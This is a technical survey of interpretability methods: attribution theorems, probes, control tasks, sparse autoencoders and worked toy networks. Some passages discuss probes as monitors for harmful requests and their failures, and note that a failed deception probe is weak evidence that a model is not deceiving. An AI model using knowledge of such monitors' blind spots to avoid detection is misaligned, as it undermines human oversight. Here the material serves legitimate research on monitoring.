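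Two models can receive the same attribution from a complete method yet respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Take a single feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Model A is $f(t) = t$. Model B is $f(t) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$, which rises to 3 at $t = 1$ and falls to 2 at $t = 2$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. A complete method's scores must add up to that difference, so it gives the feature a score of 2 in both models. Yet a small increase from 2 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. If the feature were an applicant's savings and the output a credit score, the applicant would be advised to save more under model A and less under model B, but the explanation would be the same. With more features, this can happen to each one separately. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution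 from First Principles*, prove that when a model depends on a single feature, a complete method that gives ignored features zero must assign that feature $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline, whatever the function does in between.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP scores. Both methods satisfy its two conditions, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

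The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which is not a complete method. For a small enough change, the gradient distinguishes model A (slope 1) from model B (slope −1), though it can fail for a larger one. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and can be found by dividing a share by the distance from the baseline. Running the model again also works. At an input of 2.1, model A outputs 2.1 and model B outputs 1.9, so a single forward pass tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should define the task first, because repeated runs of the model can then do better than many of the more complex methods. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist in the class, but not how often training produces one.

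*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result and identifies conditions under which scores are useful. It assumes that someone already knows the model's class and its output at one input. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows the candidate models to a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the set can fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for arbitrary differentiable functions, and SHAP is uninformative for arbitrary decision trees. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP does if the tree is known to be shallow. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

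The standard is demanding. Learning the exact slope at one point rules out many functions, and Günther and colleagues count such an explanation as non-trivial, but the remaining functions can be just as complicated as before. That may satisfy somebody who cares only about tiny changes to one input, but it should not satisfy an auditor who wants to know how a lender's model treats people in general. Günther and colleagues doubt that present methods could meet the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. Their analysis covers tabular data, and they leave images to later work.

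Analysts often drop a feature when its average SHAP value across a dataset is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that this is safe if the analyst both computes and averages the values over an extended distribution in which the features vary independently. A small average then guarantees that some function that ignores the feature closely approximates the model. The average uses far more information than a SHAP value at a single input.

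Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose giving up completeness. They keep linearity, define scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build scores for other models from these. For two features between 0 and 1, one version scores each feature by the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies from 0 to 1. For the product $x_1x_2$, the scores are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$, which don't sum to the output.

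### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often pick out different features as important for the same prediction, which they called the "disagreement problem." Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants often used to study predictions of reoffending. The methods again ranked the features differently within a single prediction and often disagreed on the top two. But when Koenen and Wright followed one feature across many defendants, the methods other than plain gradients largely agreed on which defendants its scores were higher or lower for.

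That pattern fits their explanation that the methods mostly differ in what they measure. In a model that adds up its features, changing the baseline shifts all of one feature's scores by the same amount. The old and new scores still rise and fall together across people, but the feature's rank in one person's list may change from first to last.

They also trained a small ReLU network on 2,000 simulated examples in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise and $X_2$ averaged 2. Suppose $X_2$ is exactly 2 in one example and the network has learned the rule perfectly. The gradient for $X_2$ is then 1, gradient times input gives 2, and integrated gradients from the average input give 0. All three are right, because the outcome rises one for one with $X_2$, $X_2$ contributes 2 units to it, and $X_2$ is at its average. The trained network behaved similarly, with gradients for $X_2$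 close to 1 in every example and other scores that varied with the feature's value and the baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for smooth functions, if an attribution method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the function ignores, its scores equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the function, they can bound the remainder using the function's greatest curvature. A linear model has no remainder, so all such methods agree. In the product example, gradient times difference gives (6, 6), and the remainder subtracts 3 from each score to give (3, 3). The bound grows with the number of features, so it may guarantee little for a photograph.

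Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different quantities, but some disagreements are errors. Two programs that estimate Shapley values with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing features should agree up to sampling error, and if they don't, at least one is wrong. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a set of scores, which would make such checks possible. In their view, every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heat map is hard to interpret when its assumptions aren't reported.

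### Attribution in language models

For an image classifier, the obvious output to explain is usually the score of the winning category. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so the user has to choose which number to explain before applying any of the formulas.

The choice of which quantity to explain can reverse the result. In an invented example, a model given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" assigns "Canberra" a score of 12 and "Sydney" a score of 10. Replacing "Australia" with a neutral word lowers both scores by 7. Replacing "capital" lowers the score for "Canberra" by 4 and raises the score for "Sydney" by 1. If the quantity to explain is the score for "Canberra", occlusion gives "Australia" 7 and "capital" 4. If the quantity is the 2-point lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney", occlusion gives "Australia" 0 and "capital" 5. The first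 result concerns why the model named Canberra at all, and the second concerns why it preferred Canberra to Sydney.

To explain a whole statement, one can use the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear, so a prompt word's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the answer's tokens. The usual procedure keeps the answer fixed and measures how its probability changes when the prompt is changed.

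The earlier tokens of an answer are also inputs to the later ones. If the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens, "Can" and "berra", the second depends heavily on the first. An attribution for "berra" alone may therefore give most of the credit to "Can" and very little to the prompt.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text because words are discrete. No word lies halfway between "river" and nothing, so gradient methods work on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and combine the numbers for each token into one score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. That vector and the points along the path from it to the input usually match no token, so the network has to process inputs unlike those it was trained on. Occlusion can delete a word or replace it with a neutral one, but deletion can break the grammar and replacement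 adds its own meaning.

Individual tokens are impractical as features in a long prompt, because a prompt of 10,000 tokens has $2^{10{,}000}$ subsets. If the features are instead 12 retrieved documents, there are 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to compute exact Shapley values for a short answer. Occlusion would need only 13 passes, but it fails when documents repeat one another. If two of them contain the same date, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero even though the answer depends on having at least one. Shapley values would divide the credit between them. This is the opposite of occlusion's error in the product example, where both features are necessary and it counts the same output twice.

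The ranking of methods by computation can change too. With a fixed answer of 200 tokens, one forward pass gives the probability of every token, so occluding 40 sentences one at a time takes 41 forward passes and yields a separate set of scores for each token. Computing a separate gradient for each token takes one forward pass but 200 backward passes. For a single set of scores covering the whole answer, the gradient again needs the least computation, with one forward pass and one backward pass.

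Attention weights show how much each position draws on the others, so they might provide attribution without extra computation. Barez and colleagues recount a dispute among researchers over whether attention is enough to explain a model. They also survey training-data attribution, which traces an output to examples in the training data instead of to parts of the prompt.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers must also choose whether to keep that reasoning fixed as they alter the prompt. If they keep it fixed, the scores measure only the prompt's direct effect on the final answer, and a fact that the model copied from the prompt into its reasoning may score close to zero. If the model writes new reasoning for each altered prompt, the scores also include the prompt's indirect effect through the reasoning, but each altered prompt may take thousands of forward passes.

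## Decodability: what can be read out of the activations

Attribution scores describe the input, so even correct scores don't show what information the network holds at a given layer. A probe tests for one property at a time, such as whether a request is harmful.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

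Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds $b$, and the sigmoid turns the total into a probability. If $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe's probability is 0.88.

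The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on $h$'s component along that direction. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a property with many possible values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has one set of weights per value. Alain and Bengio note that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

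### Training and testing a probe

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) followed the full procedure for a probe that detects harmful requests. The labelled inputs came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The same alarming words are used in both classes, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person.

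Tsatsos ran the prompts through four open base models, recorded the residual stream after each layer, and averaged it over the last eight tokens. He trained a linear probe on one layer. For testing, he held out whole types of prompt together with their counterparts, so that the alarming words in the test prompts never appeared in the training prompts. He chose the layer using only the training prompts, because picking the layer that does best on the test prompts would inflate the result.

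Tsatsos next tested the probes on shifted data, meaning inputs from a different source. He used 2,474 prompts from two other collections, including 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. Finally, he compared the probes with classifiers trained on the text alone, using counts of words or short strings of characters.

Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On XSTest the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On the other prompts the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts. They had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm, which the XSTest results alone would not have shown. Tsatsos also reports a worse case from Wang and colleagues (2026),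 whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word counts performed as well as those probes, and both failed on new data.

Replacing the model is another kind of shift. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models that developers had trained further from the base model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

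A probe that does no better than a text-only classifier may still be informative, depending on the question. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied whether six open models could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. Classifiers that counted short word sequences separated the two well, so the texts contained the information. Probes also separated them well, so the information had reached the models' internal state. But the models' own answers did not separate them, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI. The probe adds little to the word-sequence classifier for monitoring here, but it helps explain the bad answers by ruling out that the models failed to take in the relevant cues.

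Laubrock found a similar gap for negated statements. Probes decoded whether the statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly. Further training into an assistant fixed these answers, although it made answers to the authorship question worse on average.

### What probes were for

Alain and Bengio introduced probes to see how useful each layer's activations were for the network's own task and to diagnose networks that trained badly, not to look for hidden knowledge. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the input pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error rate fell over successive blocks, apart from one tiny increase, and reached 31 per cent at the last block.

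They also built a network that was deliberately too deep, with 128 layers and a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, so the problem wasn't visible in its error rate, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a network has learned anything, because a property can become easier to decode in later layers even without training. In their digit-recognising network, the probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the layers while the weights were still random.

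### The information argument

Probes improve with depth, even though later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones, because a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the information from a layer.

The first premise is that, rounding aside, the input fixes the activations. The second is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $y$ is the property, $x$ the input and $h$ the activations, then

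$$I(y; h) \le I(y; x).$$

The mutual information $I(y; x)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and processing the photograph cannot yield more information about the answer than the photograph itself contains.

It follows that a probe with unlimited capacity and training data could do at least as well from the raw input. Its success on the activations would show only that the network had not discarded the information. Even that may be trivial for a language model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from them. Recovering it is also processing, so the inequality holds in both directions,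 and the input and the activations contain the same amount of information. Their proof ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic and doesn't cover layers that discard detail, such as the last layers of an image classifier.

Layers therefore differ in how easily a probe of a given kind can extract the property. Suppose the input is two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the property is whether they differ. No linear probe on $(a, b)$ gets more than three of the four cases right. Now let a layer compute $u = a + b$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. The property equals $u - 2v$, so a linear probe on this layer gets every case right, even though the layer has lost information by mapping (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same values. Alain and Bengio illustrate the same point with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of its file. The bytes hold more information, but a person can recognize the lion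 only from the photograph.

### Should the probe be simple?

A simple probe makes sense if the aim is to measure how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues objected that researchers usually described their aim as finding how much information the activations contain. For that purpose, they should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weak probe underestimates the information. On this view, there is no real difference between the activations encoding a property and the probe learning the task.

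Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much grammatical information is held in BERT, an early language model from Google, for eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT held more information about parts of speech in only five languages. It held more about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent. In Turkish, BERT appeared to hold less information about parts of speech than fastText, which is impossible in theory because the word can be worked out from its BERT vector. The estimates therefore partly reflected how hard it is to learn from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted rather than how much there is, but left open how to define ease of extraction.

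One definition already existed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) fixes a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and measures how much the input helps the best of them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x).$$

The first term is the lowest average error, in bits, that a predictor in the family can reach without $x$, and the second is the lowest with $x$. In the two-bit example, the usable information for linear probes is zero at the input and one bit after the layer. Similarly, an encrypted message contains the enemy's plans, but only someone who can decrypt it can use them. Computation can therefore create usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't break the data processing inequality, because the inequality concerns ordinary information, which computation doesn't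 increase.

The amount of training data also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that are easy to learn from the activations need only a short message, so the measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) similarly revised the earlier argument to measure how much a learner can extract after a given number of examples. With very few examples, a learner that used BERT's long vectors did worse than one that ignored them and predicted from the overall frequency of each label. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough learner, their measure gives the same result as the earlier 2020 argument.

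These replies support the use of simple probes, but they also show that whether a property is decodable depends on the kind of probe, the amount of training data and the comparison. A claim that a property is decodable needs to include all three.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) is the best-known attempt to check whether a probe is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 used in the real task, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its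 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can also memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Selectivity could also change the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's accuracy might be slightly higher because probes can recognise individual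 words more easily from it.

Pimentel and colleagues doubted that memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. They added that the control task is a strange standard for a linguistic task because its ideal solution is a look-up table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The explanation it considered was that control tasks assume the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. But activations usually contain the identity of the word, which is all the control task requires.

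Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a control that scrambles or simplifies the activations instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that this control is equivalent to the label-based one if both are random.

Control tasks also fail to detect the problem that Tsatsos found. A linear probe that detects harmful requests by their alarming words could have high selectivity, because it would do badly on random labels. Such a probe relies on a real pattern in the data, but the pattern is in the wording rather than the harmfulness of the request. Current work therefore puts more weight on text-only classifiers and shifted test data, though Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for a probe's accuracy.

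Some researchers now design controls to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control gave every position its own random label. A second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only usable clue. At the layers the paper focused on, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

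### When the label stands for two things

A probe trained on a language model's correct and incorrect answers might detect whether an answer is correct or whether the model judges it to be correct, because the two usually coincide. Neither a text-only classifier nor a control task shows which of these the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them by looking at answers the model had misjudged.

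Lu tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave a confident yes or no for both answers. The activations came from the last token of each answer, before the model had received the follow-up question.

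This gives four groups of answers. The table shows invented activations in which the second number tracks the model's verdict more strongly than the first tracks correctness.

| Group | Answer | Model's verdict | Activation | Score on (2, 4) | Score on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Accepts | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| B | Correct | Rejects | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| C | Wrong | Accepts | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
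| D | Wrong | Rejects | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |

A simple linear probe uses the difference between two classes' average activations as its weights. If most of the correct answers are in group A and most of the wrong ones in group D, this difference is close to A − D = (2, 4). The probe separates A from D easily, but it scores the wrong answers in C above the correct ones in B. To isolate correctness, Lu compared correct with wrong answers separately for each verdict and averaged the two differences. In the table, A − C and B − D are both (2, 0), and a probe with these weights correctly ranks B above C. Comparing the two verdicts separately for correct and wrong answers, and averaging again, gives a direction for the model's verdict.

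Lu first built ordinary correctness probes on one kind of question, without using the verdicts, and tested them on the other kind. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to rank confidently accepted wrong answers above confidently rejected correct ones, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that truly tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5.

Even after Lu separated the two directions, the correctness direction predicted correctness poorly. On new subjects, its AUCs were 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing, while the verdict direction predicted the model's verdict with AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928. Even on new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases. The pattern also held on two standard question sets that Lu had not used to fit the directions, and differences in the answers' length and probability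 did not explain it.

The result can fall below chance if the two signals overlap. Suppose correctness shifts both activations by 1, up for correct answers and down for wrong ones, and the verdict shifts the second activation by 3. Group B is at (1, −2) and group C is at (−1, 2). The averaged correctness direction is (2, 2), which scores B at −2 and C at 2. The stronger verdict signal reverses the ranking even though the weights come from a fair comparison.

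These probes may still be useful on ordinary data, where correctness and the model's verdict mostly agree. Lu selected confident disagreements and did not measure how common they are. Lu also used only differences between averages, so a non-linear probe or one trained for a specific task might do better. But a probe meant to catch confident errors has to work on the answers in group C, and these probes rated those answers too highly.

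### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe can fail even when the network holds the information. The linear probe on the two input bits fails because the property isn't a weighted sum of them. The information may also be at another layer or token position, or the probe may have had too few examples. A failed probe for deception is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) advise testing probes over a range of complexities, and trusting a difference between two layers or models more if it persists across that range.

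Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the output depends on it.

Probes also detect only properties that researchers have labelled. Probes trained for harm, sentiment and truth will miss a concept that nobody has named or collected labelled data for.

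### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to remove that limit by learning the directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to take in an activation vector and reproduce it through a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In its basic form it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where $z$ is the list of features and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction. Training minimises

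$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few of them. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. There are usually many more features than numbers in $h$, so that each feature can be specialised. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label for it, such as "legal language", whereas a probe needs labels before it is trained.

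Researchers can also combine the two methods. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a method that picks the features whose average activity differs most between two classes, then trains a linear probe on those features alone. This again requires labels, but the probe's weights refer to features that a person can inspect.

Joshi and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't support treating the features as a list of the concepts the network uses. Training finds a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but other descriptions may do so equally well. The paper cites mathematical results showing that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot determine the underlying variables.

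The training objective can favour a misleading description. Suppose a model represents "German" and "poem" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. A German poem activates both, so describing it with two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "German poem" feature that points halfway between them adds only √2, or about 1.41. If German poems are common in the data, the autoencoder may learn the combined feature even though the model has two separate directions. The features it learns depend on the penalty, the number of features and the training texts as well as on the model.

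The labels are uncertain for a different reason. The usual automatic test checks whether a label predicts when the feature will be active on new text, but Joshi and colleagues report a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that scores on this test can be high even on random structure. Alain and Bengio's result with untrained layers makes this less surprising. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a feature could respond to a single word and get an accurate label without reflecting anything the network had learned. Researchers therefore need to compare a score with the same score for a randomised network, much as they need to compare a probe's accuracy with a baseline.

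Features may not carry over to a related model either. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions. The base-model autoencoder for Mistral-7B worked almost as well as one trained on the chat model, but the one for the first version of Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

Joshi and colleagues describe a variant, the sparse shift autoencoder, that adds some of the missing assumptions. It learns from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under stated conditions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. The guarantee covers only concepts that vary separately in the data, so if every change in sentiment comes with a change in topic, the method cannot distinguish the two.

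## One small network examined both ways

A network with two hidden units is small enough that anyone can work out its attribution scores and probe results by hand. Network A takes three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1, and computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c), \qquad y = 1 - h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $h_1$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and 0 otherwise. The output $y$ is therefore 1 whenever $a$ or $b$ is 1. The unit $h_2$ copies $c$, but its weight in the output is zero. The network could be a fire alarm in which $a$ and $b$ are two smoke detectors and $c$ records whether the lights are on.

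### Saturation

Suppose all three inputs are 1. The sum inside the first ReLU is then −1, and a small change in $a$ or $b$ leaves it negative, so the gradient is 0 for both. The gradient for $c$ is also 0 because of the zero weight. Occlusion, which sets one input at a time to 0, also gives 0 for all three inputs, since either detector keeps the alarm on without the other.

Integrated gradients, with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, raises all three inputs together. Along this path, $h_1$ falls from 1 to 0 by the halfway point and then stays at 0, so the output's slope with respect to each of $a$ and $b$ is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, which averages 0.5. For Shapley values, whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes first adds 1 to the output and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Both methods give (0.5, 0.5, 0).

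The zeros are correct, but they don't measure how much each input contributed to the output, because the output has saturated, meaning it has levelled off and no longer responds to changes in the inputs that raised it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a network that is the same as network A without $c$.

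Saturation affects the gradient more often than it affects occlusion. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the one-input network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, but occlusion correctly gives 1. Occlusion misses the effect only when a second input is sufficient by itself, as in network A.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports saturation in trained networks, including an image classifier, a model that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a target, and a language model. The language model test used 20 passages, scaling the vectors of ten preceding words from zero to full strength and tracking the probability of the next word. In all but one passage, the probability started near zero and levelled off by full strength. In one passage, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after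 "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated-gradients attribution was 0.66.

### What a probe recovers from network A

Suppose someone records $h_1$ and $h_2$ for all eight possible inputs, each equally likely, and trains probes on them. A probe for $c$ is right every time, because $h_2$ equals $c$.

A probe for $a$ does worse. In two of the eight cases $h_1$ is 1, and $a$ must be 0. In the other six $h_1$ is 0, and $a$ is 1 in four of them, so the best guess is 1. The probe therefore gets six of the eight cases right, or 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A more powerful probe could not improve on this, because the activations are the same whether the smoke reached one detector, the other or both.

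The probe results and the attribution scores therefore rank $a$ and $c$ in opposite orders. The layer stores $c$ perfectly, although $c$ has no effect on the output. The input $a$ does affect the output, but the layer stores it only as part of "$a$ or $b$", which a probe would recover with 100 per cent accuracy.

Trained networks can keep information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one model's sentence vectors with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same kind of model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. The rules used to pick out past-tense sentences made some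 mistakes, so a little variation in tense may have remained in the training data.

Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same model from random word vectors and trained it on ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Most of the tense information was already in the input, like $c$ in network A, and the model had not removed it.

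### A second network with the same outputs

Network B computes

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b), \quad g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \quad y = g_1 + g_2 - g_3.$$

It counts the detectors that report smoke and subtracts 1 if both do. It has no connection to $c$.

| $a$ | $b$ | A: $h_1$ | B: $g_1, g_2, g_3$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
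| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The outputs also match between these values. For nonnegative $a$ and $b$, both networks return the smaller of $a + b$ and 1. Every attribution worked out above is therefore the same for B at (1, 1, 1). The gradient is zero in A because the ReLU is off, and zero in B because all three ReLUs are on and a small rise in $a$ raises $g_1$ and $g_3$ by equal amounts, which cancel in the output.

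The probe results are different for B. A probe on its hidden layer recovers $a$ with 100 per cent accuracy, because $g_1$ equals $a$, but predicts $c$ no better than chance.

### The argument from implementation invariance

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives two such networks the same scores. The paper treats this as a requirement because attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, and that task does not involve how the network is built. Training might also reach different weights for the same function depending on where it started, and it would be odd for the explanation to change with the weights. New methods still aim for this property, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes a proof that its method has it.

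The same property is why integrated gradients cannot show how a network computes its output, and the argument applies to every method that has it:

1. A method that depends only on the input-output function gives the same result for two networks that compute the same function.
2. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, as A and B do for inputs between 0 and 1.
3. The method's result therefore cannot show which of those ways a network uses.

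*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much recording interior units helps to distinguish two systems with matching outputs. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and the other is a one-way chain of units. Both are noisy, but their outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay therefore gives no evidence about which system is running, however many trials the experimenter performs. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials on average, and recording all four units does so after about four. The experimenter here already has both designs and only has to choose between them, which is much easier than working out an unknown one.

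### Methods that do depend on the implementation

The argument does not cover every attribution method. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it according to their contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT does the same with changes from a baseline. Both methods use the recorded activations of the hidden units, so their scores can differ between networks with equal outputs.

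The appendix to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates this with the following pair, which agree for every input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 1), $f$ and $g$ both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both, but DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. In $f$, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In $g$, the inner ReLU reduces the change of 3 in $x_1$ to 2, and the outer ReLU leaves the contributions unchanged.

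DeepLIFT nevertheless gives A and B the same scores. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that DeepLIFT's standard rule, Rescale, is equivalent to integrated gradients within a single layer, and A and B each have only one layer of ReLUs.

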